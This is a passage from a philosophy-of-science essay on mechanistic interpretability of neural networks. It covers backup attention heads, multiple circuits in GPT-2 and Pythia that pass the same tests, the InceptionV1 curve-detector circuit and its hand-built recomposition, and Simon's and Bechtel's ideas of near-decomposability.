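No De-Coupling defines a mechanism's components as a set of parts with no redundant members, such that every cause of a change in the phenomenon also affects a member of the set. A alone doesn't meet this condition, because stimulating B raises the output without affecting A. As the theory stands, B alone is enough, since stimulating B affects B, ablating A triggers B, and the sentence can affect B too, as the experiment with A held fixed showed. The theory therefore includes B and excludes A, when for the intact model it should do the reverse. The car example had the same problem, with the wheels making the engine redundant, and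 counting only direct effects fixes both cases. Ablating A directly affects only A, so the set must include both heads as components.

This repaired verdict does not use the double ablation, which is the best evidence that B is a backup. B counts as part of the circuit because stimulating it raises the output. By that reasoning, any head that a researcher could force to write "Mary" into the residual stream would also count, even one that never handles names. Borrowing the matching condition would help, because requiring stimulation to stay within what a head does on ordinary text would exclude heads that never write names. The real backup heads would still count, because Rushing and Nanda found that they copy names on some ordinary text. They also start copying names on the name task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

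Whether B should count as part of the circuit still depends on the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is the undamaged model's preference for "Mary", B contributes nothing and an explanation can leave it out. But Craver includes non-standard conditions in a full description of a phenomenon, and ablating A is one of them. An explanation that covers both the original 3 and the 2.5 that remains after ablating A must include B.

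## When several circuits pass the same tests

Craver's demand that an explanation include all and only the relevant components assumes that there is one set of them. Circuit researchers usually assume this too. They speak of "the" indirect object identification circuit, and most automatic search methods return one circuit per task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that these methods average each connection's score over all the examples without checking whether the model handles them the same way. Suppose one head has an effect of 4 on half the sentences and none on the rest, while another head does the reverse. Both average 2, so both enter the circuit, although the model never uses them together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes an alternative method that extracts a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and keeps the components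 that appear in a chosen share of those circuits.

The harder cases are those where several circuits pass the tests for the same behaviour on the same examples. Chen and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks don't account for this possibility, because they score methods either on recovering one planted circuit or on finding the smallest circuit that works.

### Every explanation of a toy network

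In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subgraph of this network by itself and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They then found an average of about 536 consistent ways per circuit to read the neurons as logic gates.

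One neuron can be read as computing two different functions. Suppose its activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. If activations above 0.5 count as "on", the neuron computes OR. If only activations above 1.5 count, it computes AND. Both readings fit everything the neuron does, but they belong to different algorithms.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that match its variables. A match is perfect if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always give the same output. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches that they could not reduce further, with some for each algorithm. Interventions therefore did not settle which algorithm the network used.

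Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

XOR has only four input combinations, so a subgraph has to get very little right to pass. A language model's inputs vary far more, which might rule out most of the alternatives.

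### Two subgraphs of GPT-2 that both score 100%

Chen and colleagues looked for alternatives in GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification. They wanted subgraphs that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. Their search gives each of about 32,500 edges an adjustable score and leaves the model's weights alone. It rewards a subgraph for choosing the right name, for having few edges, and for leaving the rest of the network unable to do the task. Once they had one subgraph, R, they searched again with an extra penalty:

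overlap penalty = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the total number of edges, lₑ is an edge's score, and σ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how likely the search is to keep the edge. The penalty applies only to edges in R, so it pushes the new search towards other edges. Chen and colleagues call this repulsion.

They obtained two subgraphs, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Each chose the right name 100% of the time, and removing either one lowered the network's score to about 46%, close to guessing. A and B shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in the two combined. Random subgraphs of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. Without repulsion, two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%, so repulsion accounts for only part of the difference.

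A and B differ in their components as well as in the connections between them. Their components overlap by 64.2%, but one would expect an overlap of about 54% by chance, because each subgraph uses roughly 70% of all the components.

Chen and colleagues then collected 20 subgraphs by repulsion, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one subgraph, only 11 appeared in all 20. They take this as evidence against a common core. But each subgraph contained only about 3% of the edges, so even one edge would almost never appear in all 20 by chance. The 11 edges also scored over 90% by themselves. They look like a small common core, even if most of each subgraph lies outside it.

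Within the 11 edges they found three that scored 86.7% alone. These form a chain from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of a head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Oddly, Wang and colleagues classified this head as a negative name mover, which makes the model less likely to output the names it attends to. The chain probably works because it supplies nothing to the head's queries or keys, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" ahead. The chain would then solve the task by counting names, which is not how Wang and colleagues describe the intact model.

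The intact model doesn't seem to depend on the chain either. Cutting any one of the three edges breaks the chain, but the model's accuracy stayed at 99.8% or more. Cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, and this drop must involve other routes through the same components.

When Chen and colleagues barred all three edges from the search, they could not find a subgraph that scored above 80% on the whole task. They found good ones after separating the sentences by the order of the names, and concluded that the three edges are not essential. This is weak evidence, because separating the sentences makes the task easier. If every sentence begins like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", the answer is always the first name, and a subgraph can succeed without detecting which name occurs twice.

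### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and varied the words. In their copying task, the model reads five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and must then supply the sixth. They sorted words into four bands by how often the words occur in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran three searches for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

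Circuits from the same band were slightly more alike than circuits from different bands. In the largest model the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. To find out whether the difference mattered, they used a transfer test. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured the improvement on every band:

transfer = average improvement on the other bands / improvement on the edges' own band

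In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own band and by 0.733 on the other bands, so transfer was 97%. Transfer was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by less than 0.03 in every model. So edges that seemed specific to rare words were nearly as useful for common ones.

About 90% of these edges were also unstable, appearing in only one of three searches on the same band. By contrast, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of a circuit's accuracy in the four larger models. The edges common to every condition formed a smaller core with a disproportionate number of previous token heads and, in the three largest models, many induction heads.

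Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms by using, as a positive control, the small transformers that copy or answer from memory depending on a cue. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different rules by 21%. Transfer between the rules was about −6%, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the result for word frequency more convincing, although rival mechanisms in a large language model may be harder to separate than two rules trained into a small one. The search also keeps or discards each edge at all token positions together, so it could miss a difference that exists only at some positions.

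### Redundant mechanisms

One explanation is that the network has several mechanisms for the same behaviour. Biologists call a system degenerate when structurally different parts can perform the same function. For example, glucagon from the pancreas and adrenaline from the adrenal glands can both raise blood sugar. Chen and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. In their account, the alternative subgraphs are active in the intact model, unlike backup heads.

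If they are right, A and B are both incomplete lists of the relevant components. A list of "all and only the relevant components" would have to include both, along with any other subgraphs that work. The 20 subgraphs together already cover about 23% of the network's edges, so the complete list might not be sparse.

Chen and colleagues' results count against treating A and B as independent mechanisms. If they were independent, GPT-2 could rely on B after losing A, as a person who loses one kidney can rely on the other. But removing A makes the model fail the task, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges and the rest of the network remain. The 96 edges that A and B share may be responsible, especially if they include the three-edge chain, since removing that chain alone makes the model fail. In that case, A and B depend on a common part, so they are not two complete mechanisms. Bayat Makou and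 colleagues are more cautious, saying only that their results are consistent with degeneracy.

### Tests that are too easy to pass

The search might also find subgraphs that can do the task alone but that the intact network does not rely on. Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument for multiple circuits makes this more plausible. They treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the output and count the possible combinations. Suppose 20 edges each contribute between 0 and 1. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them, and the total always lies between 0 and 10. Rounded to one decimal place, the total has only 101 possible values, so at least 1,830 of the choices must give the same rounded total.

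This argument shows that some subgraphs agree with one another, but we have to assume separately that they also agree with the full model. More importantly, the same counting would work for any 20 numbers, so it gives no reason to think that training produced a separate mechanism for each combination.

Setting everything outside a subgraph to zero also breaks the matching condition of interlevel experiments, because a component may receive inputs that never occur in the intact model. The three-edge chain is probably an example, if its head attends evenly only because the queries and keys are missing.

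A stricter test reduces the variety of circuits that pass. Chen and colleagues also tried a search method called Edge Pruning. When they trained it only to choose the right name, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%, compared with 34% when they trained it to match the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. They suggest that the second requirement retains edges that have nothing to do with the task. That may be true of some edges, but the overlap could also be higher because choosing the right name is too easy a test.

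On this explanation, A can pass the tests even if it includes edges that contribute nothing in the intact model or omits edges that do contribute.

### One mechanism at a coarser grain

The 75 copying circuits could be samples of a single mechanism that researchers have described in too much detail. When edges can replace each other, a search that removes one edge at a time keeps only one of them, and small differences in the text may determine which. Physiologists explain how a ventricle contracts without naming every muscle cell. Similarly, the components of copying may be a group of previous token heads and a group of induction heads, with enough connections between them.

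This is the best explanation of Bayat Makou and colleagues' results. Both the edges and the activations transfer between bands. When the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from a text in one band to a text in another, the four larger models gave the first text's answer at least 94% of the time. The groups of heads can then satisfy "all and only", although no list of individual edges would.

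To treat two circuits as one mechanism, we need a standard for when they are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They test for equivalence without having to state the algorithm. For each of two networks, they make variants by altering components outside its circuit. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. The score is close to 1 if these resemblances don't distinguish the two networks.

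To check the test, they wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count. The sorting algorithms scored an average of 0.43 against each other and 0.01 against the counting ones. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 models scored 0.13 against Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

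Sun and Toneva also show why an interpretation has to specify a level of detail. If it specifies only which output goes with which input, every accurate subgraph implements it, and A and B are trivially the same. If it specifies every weight, no two networks with different weights count as the same. A useful description of copying should leave out which edges the search happened to keep, but still be specific enough to be false of a network that answers from memory.

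Their test would be hard to apply to A and B, because it assumes that one can alter components outside a circuit without changing the mechanism. Most of B's edges lie outside A, so an alteration that is harmless if A is the circuit could disable B.

### No single correct decomposition

Williams and colleagues support their case against a single true decomposition by pointing out that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. An account of the brain can treat a neuron's firing as a single activity, and another account can explain that firing in terms of ion channels, but neither is more mechanistic than the other.

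But nesting doesn't explain A and B, because both consist of the same kind of edge and are supposed to explain the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point about their toy networks. Explanations with different aims can coexist, so they held the aim and the method of simplification fixed to find explanations that really conflict.

A and B make different predictions about removing edges found only in A. The model should perform worse if it relies on A but not if it relies on B, so at most one of them is right about a given cut. This is a problem for a pluralist who would accept both circuits if both are useful for prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues take pluralism seriously and compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but, unlike A and B, make identical predictions. Pluralism allows "all and only"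 to mean different things at different levels, but it doesn't make two conflicting lists at the same level correct.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Bayat Makou and colleagues say that specific evidence for independent pathways would require ablating several circuits. In GPT-2, one could remove the 1,062 edges found only in A, then the 1,193 found only in B, then both sets, keeping the 96 common edges throughout. The replacement values should come from other sentences to keep activations closer to their normal range.

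It would also help to measure whether each subgraph, run alone, produces the same intermediate signals as the intact model, such as the position signal that determines which name the name movers avoid. Another useful test is whether B still answers correctly when it receives intermediate activations from A.

| Explanation | Removing the separate edges | Signals when A or B runs alone | Passing A's activations to B |
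|---|---|---|---|
| Several redundant mechanisms | Little effect for either set, a large effect for both | Each matches some of the intact model's signals | Fails if the mechanisms work differently |
| Tests that are too weak | Little effect even for both sets | Differ from the intact model's | Usually fails |
| One mechanism at a coarser grain | Little effect for either set, more for both | Match the intact model's | Works |

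We can't tell from the removals alone whether the mechanisms are redundant or there is one coarse mechanism with interchangeable connections, so we also need the last column. B should be able to use A's signal if both represent the position of "John" in the same way, but probably can't if one finds that position and the other counts names.

Pluralism implies no particular result for these experiments. It would gain support if two decompositions held up in all of them and each proved better for a different purpose, such as one predicting the model's mistakes on unusual sentences and the other showing how to correct them.

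## Decomposition, localization and recomposition: the curve-detection circuit

Before automatic circuit searches were common, researchers at OpenAI used slower methods to study InceptionV1, a 2014 neural network that classifies photographs. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues investigated what ten of its neurons respond to. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they traced how earlier neurons produce those responses, then set the weights of a new network by hand to produce the same responses. Kästner and Crook, as well as Rabiza, use this work as their main example because it includes all three strategies that mechanists think biologists use to discover mechanisms.

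### Three strategies and how they fail

Decomposition and localization come from Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993). Decomposition divides a system into parts, or its behaviour into sub-functions, and localization assigns the sub-functions to parts. The book treats both as heuristics that are useful but can mislead.

Rabiza distinguishes structural decomposition, which separates parts by properties such as size and shape, from functional decomposition, which separates the jobs that together produce the behaviour. Structural decomposition of the heart gives chambers and valves, while functional decomposition divides pumping into filling, squeezing and preventing backflow. Scientists usually revise both until they fit together.

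A structural decomposition fails if its parts, like quarter-neurons, have boundaries unrelated to the work they do, and a functional decomposition fails if it lists steps that the system doesn't perform. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, discusses the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. Someone designing a governor might have it measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction. In Watt's device, arms on a spindle swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and a linkage then starts to close the steam valve. The parts have different jobs, but none calculates anything, so analysing the task in advance would not have revealed how the device works.

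Researchers often start localization by assigning a function to a single part. In 1861, Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area at the front of the brain. Bechtel and Richardson call this direct localization, and it fails when other parts turn out to share the work. In 1874, Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and assigned them to different areas, which is complex localization. Complex localization assumes each part passes its results forward, so it fails when later parts feed back to earlier ones. Bechtel still thinks it is worth starting with a simple claim, because evidence against the claim often shows how to revise it.

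Decomposition and localization are hard to apply when parts interact too strongly to have separate functions. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both.

Recomposition came later. In *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms* (2009), Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe it as conceptually reassembling the parts and operations into an organized whole, and say scientists haven't explained a phenomenon until they have done this. Their example is the daily clock of fruit flies, in which a gene makes a protein that later slows the gene's own activity. Nobody can tell just by thinking about such a loop whether it will keep oscillating or settle down, but a mathematical model showed that it could keep oscillating with biologically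 plausible parameter values.

Recomposition fails most obviously when the reassembled system doesn't behave like the original. For example, when researchers separated the clock cells of mammals, individual cells had periods from 21.25 to 26.25 hours. Explaining an animal's steady rhythm of about 24 hours therefore also required an account of how the cells synchronize. Recomposition can also fail less obviously, when the reassembled system behaves like the original but works differently.

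### From neurons to a circuit

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in an image. As in an MLP, each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and sets negative totals to zero. The first layer takes pixels as input, and each later layer takes the output of the layer before it. The designers had already decomposed the network structurally into layers and neurons, but the researchers still had to find a functional decomposition.

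According to Kästner and Crook, the researchers first used feature visualization to generate images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible. They used these images to sort the neurons of the first five layers into families that respond to similar things. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* covers 1,056 neurons in this way. One family, in the fifth layer (3b), has ten neurons whose images show curves, each at a different orientation.

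The claim that these ten neurons detect curves is a direct localization. It became a complex localization when the researchers traced the weights leading into those neurons back, family by family, to the pixels. The resulting circuit has more than 50,000 parameters. Its first neurons detect edges at particular orientations. Later ones combine edges into rough lines, then into clearer lines and early curves, and finally into the curves detected in layer 3b. Many families consist of rotated versions of one detector, so explaining one member largely explains the rest.

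A hypothetical neuron that detects arches shows how weights can combine line detectors to detect a shape. It takes input from line detectors in three places. An arch rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right, so the neuron adds 1 for each line that matches this pattern. It subtracts 1 for a line at either side that slopes the wrong way, gives level lines at the sides a weight of 0, and subtracts a constant of 1 from the total.

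| Shape | Left | Middle | Right | Total after subtracting 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Level line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Cammarata and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real neuron, 3b:379. When its total was near zero, the image tended to show straight lines or no arcs, and the most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation.

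InceptionV1 passes information only forwards, so it can't have the feedback that disrupts complex localizations in biology. Deciding which connections to include in a circuit is a more relevant problem. The same research project had also explained a car detector as a combination of detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) raises the question of what justifies such a selection and how much of the detector's behaviour the simplified circuit preserves. It offers an automatic method that extends circuits back towards the pixels and measures how much of the behaviour remains at each level of simplification.

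### Curves or clocks

Many of the photographs that most strongly activated 3b:379 showed clocks, so the neuron might have been detecting clocks, or a limited set of curved objects, rather than curves in general. Cammarata and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to rule this out.

The researchers first asked which part of each photograph activated the neuron. Before negative values are set to zero, a neuron's total is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives its exact contribution. The images they made from these contributions showed curves.

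Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one activated neuron 3b:379. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves. But the neuron fired in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak cases didn't seem to contain a curve.

Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation by its frequency to judge how much the weak cases matter. Under this weighting, three images that activate a neuron at a strength of 300 count as much as 90 images that activate it at 10, because each group contributes 900 to the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The researchers attribute the other 45% to noisy images and labelling mistakes, and some of the images labelled as unrelated did contain faint curves. Still,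 that is a lot to attribute to noise and mistakes, and the result better supports the claim that the neuron mainly detects curves than the claim that it does nothing else.

The most direct test used synthetic images. Some plain drawn arcs activated the curve neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs, whereas a neuron that recognized only particular objects, such as clocks or wheels, should respond weakly to such arcs. The response didn't depend on the arc's colour or on whether the shape was filled in. The researchers also drew angles and gradually rounded them into curves, and the strongest response increased as the shapes became rounder.

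A neuron in the next layer shows why the rival hypothesis was worth taking seriously. In tests with synthetic curves, unit 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, with some puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs made clear that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Synthetic curves alone could have misled the researchers about this unit, just as photographs of clocks alone could have misled them about 3b:379.

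The tests also exposed some limits. Barely visible changes in a curve could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations. The ten neurons also left gaps in the range of orientations, though other neurons that respond to two orientations partly fill them. Researchers later applied sparse autoencoders to these layers and found more curve detectors in the gaps, so the original family of ten was incomplete.

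### Whether recomposition is a severe test

Chris Olah built the handwritten network, and Cammarata extended it. When Cammarata and colleagues showed synthetic curves to both networks, the handwritten neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of links between neuroscience and AI safety, likewise describes the handwritten circuit as reproducing the main findings. However, the handwritten circuit was less robust to colours and textures than the original.

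Kästner and Crook call this recomposition a test severe enough to justify confidence in the proposed account of the circuit. They take the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes such a test if it agrees with the data and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false.

How severe the test was depends on the hypothesis. It was a demanding test of whether building curves from edges and lines is enough to produce the observed responses, because the handwritten network would probably have failed if the description had left out an essential step. It was less demanding if the builders adjusted the weights until the responses matched, because the adjustments could have hidden mistakes in the description, and the *NeuroAI* review calls the weights "hand-tuned". Plain synthetic curves also couldn't reveal that the handwritten network handled textures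 badly.

The other hypothesis is that InceptionV1 itself detects curves in this way. The recomposition is a much weaker test of this, because another method might have produced similar responses. Suppose a second arch detector first scores two half-arches. Each half-arch's score is one side's score plus half of the middle score, or zero if that sum is negative. The detector then adds the two half-arch scores, subtracts 1, and outputs the result, or zero if it is negative.

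| Shape | Output of the first detector | Output of the second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Arch | 2 | 2 |
| Level line | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl | 0 | 0 |
| Rises, levels off, rises again | 0 | 0.5 |

If researchers tested only the first three shapes, a handwritten copy of the first detector would match a network that used the second. They would find the difference only by testing the fourth shape or by looking for the half-arches inside the network.

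Biologists have also rebuilt mechanisms, and Knuuttila and Loettgers (2013), in *Synthetic Modeling and Mechanistic Account*, are more cautious about what this shows. They discuss the Repressilator, a loop of three genes that biologists designed with a mathematical model and inserted into bacteria. It oscillated, though irregularly. No known organism has that combination of genes, so the Repressilator shows how genes could produce a rhythm, but not how a particular animal's clock does.

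The curve circuit has an advantage over the Repressilator because the researchers took its design from the system they wanted to explain. The weights they traced are the connections through which InceptionV1's layers affect one another. Most of the evidence that InceptionV1 builds curves from lines therefore comes from this tracing, while the recomposition supports the claim that the traced steps are enough. Kästner and Crook's confidence is reasonable if it rests on both, but the recomposition alone wouldn't justify it. A more direct test of the second hypothesis would be to silence the line or early curve detectors inside InceptionV1 and check whether the responses in layer 3b change as the account predicts.

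*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found line detectors in a vision transformer that combine into a curve detector, which then combines with other line detectors into a more complex detector. This gives some further support to the claim that InceptionV1 uses this arrangement, since training seems to produce it in quite different network designs.

### Creel's objection

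Even a correct map of a circuit might not make the network understandable. According to Rabiza, the philosopher Kathleen Creel argued in 2020 that knowing a program's subcomponents and how they relate can make its structure transparent. But Creel doubted that this would work for deep neural networks. When the units are "tiny, simple, and numerous", as neurons are, Creel thinks a map of them is not enough.

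Rabiza replies that researchers can use units other than single neurons, such as circuits and patterns of activation. Some of what individual neurons do may remain obscure, but the network as a whole becomes less opaque. The curve circuit supports this reply. Cammarata and colleagues could describe the algorithm behind its 50,000 parameters in a few sentences because the families contain many near-copies.

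Rabiza's other example supports the reply less well. The features that Anthropic's researchers extracted from a layer of neurons were easier to interpret than the neurons, but there were about eight times as many to map. More interpretable units don't answer Creel unless researchers can also group them, as they grouped the curve neurons. The work can also be slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months, although they say a family's basic function is usually clear at a glance.

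### Recomposition in language models

The curve circuit dates from before most interpretability research turned to language models. Rabiza's language-model example includes decomposition and localization, but no recomposition. Wang and colleagues did recompose the indirect object identification circuit conceptually, but when they ran it by itself, it still used the weights that training had produced, so its success didn't depend on whether they understood those weights well enough to write them by hand.

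It is unclear whether anyone has since rebuilt a trained language model's circuit with handwritten weights. One obstacle is that researchers would have to discover how GPT-2 small encodes the position of "John" before they could write an S-inhibition head whose output the original name movers could use, whereas they can already draw a curve at any orientation.

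## Near-decomposability in trained networks

Decomposition and localization work only if a system's parts are separate enough that researchers can learn something by studying them one at a time. Bechtel and Richardson warn that systems sometimes fail to meet this condition. Biochemists assume that a chemical pathway meets it when they isolate the pathway's parts and use what they learn to explain the whole. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis about this practice, examines Bechtel and Richardson's challenge that pathways may lack the modular structure the practice requires. Interpretability researchers make the same assumption when they study a circuit apart from the rest of its network.

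### Simon's watchmakers

Simon (1962), in *The architecture of complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact much more strongly within groups than between groups. One example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon even out, while differences between rooms last much longer. One can therefore study each room by itself in the short run, and need only take account of the other rooms' average temperatures in the long run.

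Simon expected complex systems that evolve to have this structure, and explained why with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger group, and ten larger groups into a watch. When interrupted, Hora loses only the group he is working on.

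Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a course on computer systems, calculates how much this helps. Suppose the chance of an interruption is p = 0.01 each time a watchmaker adds a part. Adding a part then takes T = 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, and after each failure the watchmaker has to put all the earlier parts back. The expected number of steps for k parts is therefore:

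Sₖ = T + T × Sₖ₋₁ = (Tᵏ − 1) / p

For Tempus, k is 1,000, and a watch takes about 2.3 million steps. Hora assembles 111 groups per watch at about 10.6 steps each, or 1,174 steps, and so makes watches nearly 2,000 times as fast. Simon put the ratio at 4,000 because of a mistake in the last step of the calculation, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers calls it "a little optimistic" to assume that the connections between groups matter less. Those connections are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict. Suppose a unit sends a signal only if its input exceeds 1, and it receives 0.95 from its own group and 0.1 from another. The other group supplies less than a tenth of the input, but the unit would not send a signal without it. Cilliers suggests thinking of complex systems as decomposable and non-decomposable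 at the same time.

### Modularity as independent changeability

Philosophers also call a mechanism "modular" if it meets Woodward's condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the ability to intervene on one cause without disrupting the relationships among the other variables. A system can meet this condition without being nearly decomposable, and vice versa, because near-decomposability concerns how strong the causal relations are rather than whether one can change them separately.

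| System | Are interactions between the groups weak? | Can one change each relation separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms in Simon's building | Yes | Yes |
| A heart valve and a ventricle | No | Yes, since a surgeon can replace the valve |
| A densely connected network, described weight by weight | No | Yes |
| One image filter applied at two distant places | Yes | No, if the only way to change it is to change the stored weights |

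A network described weight by weight meets Woodward's modularity condition too easily for the result to be informative, because a programmer can change any weight without changing the others, however much the network's components interact. Even self-repair is compatible with modularity at this level of detail. Ablating a name mover head changes the backup heads' inputs, but not the weights that determine how they respond. A coarser description that listed only how much each head usually adds to the output would fail the condition, because ablating one head would change the figure for another.

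The choice of variables can matter even within a single attention head. Its attention proportions add up to one, so changing one means changing at least one other, but the scores from which the head computes them can change separately.

The minimal definition of a mechanism requires neither near-decomposability nor modularity. A thoroughly entangled network could therefore still be a mechanism, but researchers would have trouble explaining it part by part.

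### Two pairs of units and a rotation

Near-decomposability depends on the choice of variables too. Consider a small network with two pairs of units, A and B. In each pair the first unit drives the second, with a strength of 0.9 in pair A and 0.3 in pair B:

a₂ = 0.9 a₁

b₂ = 0.3 b₁

Nothing connects the pairs, so the system is fully decomposable. Now describe it with different variables. Mix the first units by rotating their axes 45 degrees, which gives c₁ = 0.71(a₁ + b₁) and d₁ = 0.71(b₁ − a₁), and mix the second units in the same way. The equations become:

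c₂ = 0.6 c₁ − 0.3 d₁

d₂ = −0.3 c₁ + 0.6 d₁

The coupling within each new pair is 0.6, and the coupling between the pairs has half that strength, 0.3. Someone who measured only c and d would see two groups that interact substantially, even though the network is the same. If a₁ is 2 and b₁ is 0, the first description gives a₂ = 1.8 and b₂ = 0. In the second description, c₁ is about 1.41 and d₁ is about −1.41, so c₂ is about 1.27 and d₂ is about −1.27. Converting these back gives a₂ = 1.8 and b₂ = 0 again.

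If any variables are allowed, every linear step is decomposable, because singular value decomposition always finds perfectly separate pairs. Calling a step decomposable in the variables that separate it best therefore tells us nothing about what training has produced. The best variables may also not be unique. If both pairs had a strength of 0.9, any rotation would give pairs with a coupling of 0.9 within each pair and none between them.

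A claim that a network is nearly decomposable therefore needs an independent reason for its choice of variables. An MLP's activation function again provides a reason to choose neurons over other directions. If the second units set negative values to zero, a₂ still depends only on a₁, and b₂ only on b₁, but the equations for c₂ and d₂ lose their simple form. The residual stream provides no such reason. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, its neurons may look entangled even when its features hardly interact.

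### From decomposable to integrated systems

Bechtel and Richardson arrange systems by how much the behaviour of each part depends on the others. In decomposable systems, at one end, a part's own properties largely determine what it does. Integrated systems are further along, and Bechtel describes their components as having only "first-order independence", meaning one can say what each component does, although the others may adjust how it does it. In systems at the far end, no component performs a recognizable part of the task.

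In 1993 Bechtel and Richardson placed connectionist networks, the artificial neural networks of the time, towards the least decomposable end of the range. Their book covers these networks in a part called "Emergent Mechanism", after the parts on localization. For systems that don't seem decomposable, they describe explanations that appeal to interactions between simple components without giving each component its own function. A circuit explanation that assigns copying to some attention heads and detecting repetition to others is therefore more ambitious than the explanations they expected for such networks.

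By 1997, Bechtel was more hopeful. Critics had argued that the brain is too interconnected to have separate components. Bechtel replied with Felleman and van Essen's map of the macaque's visual system. The map shows 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all possible sets. Scientists nevertheless think different regions process colour, shape and movement. Bechtel calls this weak modularity. *Cognitive Operations in Dynamically Active Brains* later described brain regions as organizing themselves into specialized components while remaining integrated.

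GPT-2's wiring is even more complete, since every attention head can read from all the heads in earlier layers. But as the macaque example shows, dense wiring alone doesn't rule out specialized parts. Whether parts are specialized depends on how strongly the connections affect what they do.

Bechtel also described an artificial network that divided up a task during training. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built a system of three networks and a fourth that selected which of them would respond. The system had to report either where a letter was or which letter it was. Training assigned the location task to a network without hidden units and the identification task to one with hidden units. Because the designers had supplied the separate networks, the experiment shows that training can distribute work among existing parts, but not that it will create such parts in a network that lacks them.

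Damaging a network does not reliably show how separate its parts are. According to Bechtel, Plaut and colleagues made two abilities fail independently by damaging a single connectionist network. Independent failures, like those that led neuroscientists to distinguish kinds of memory, therefore can't by themselves establish fully separate pathways. Bechtel thinks the two abilities failed independently because different parts of the network were doing different work, which requires only weak modularity. The same limit applies when researchers ablate two sets of attention heads and find that each ablation affects a different task.

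### Whether training meets Simon's premises

Simon assumes that a builder adds parts one at a time, that interruptions destroy unfinished work, and that finished groups survive. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not straightforwardly meet any of these assumptions. It starts with a complete network whose weights are random, then adjusts all of them slightly at each step to reduce the error. An interruption destroys little, because programmers save the weights during training. No group of neurons is ever finished and safe from further changes while training continues.

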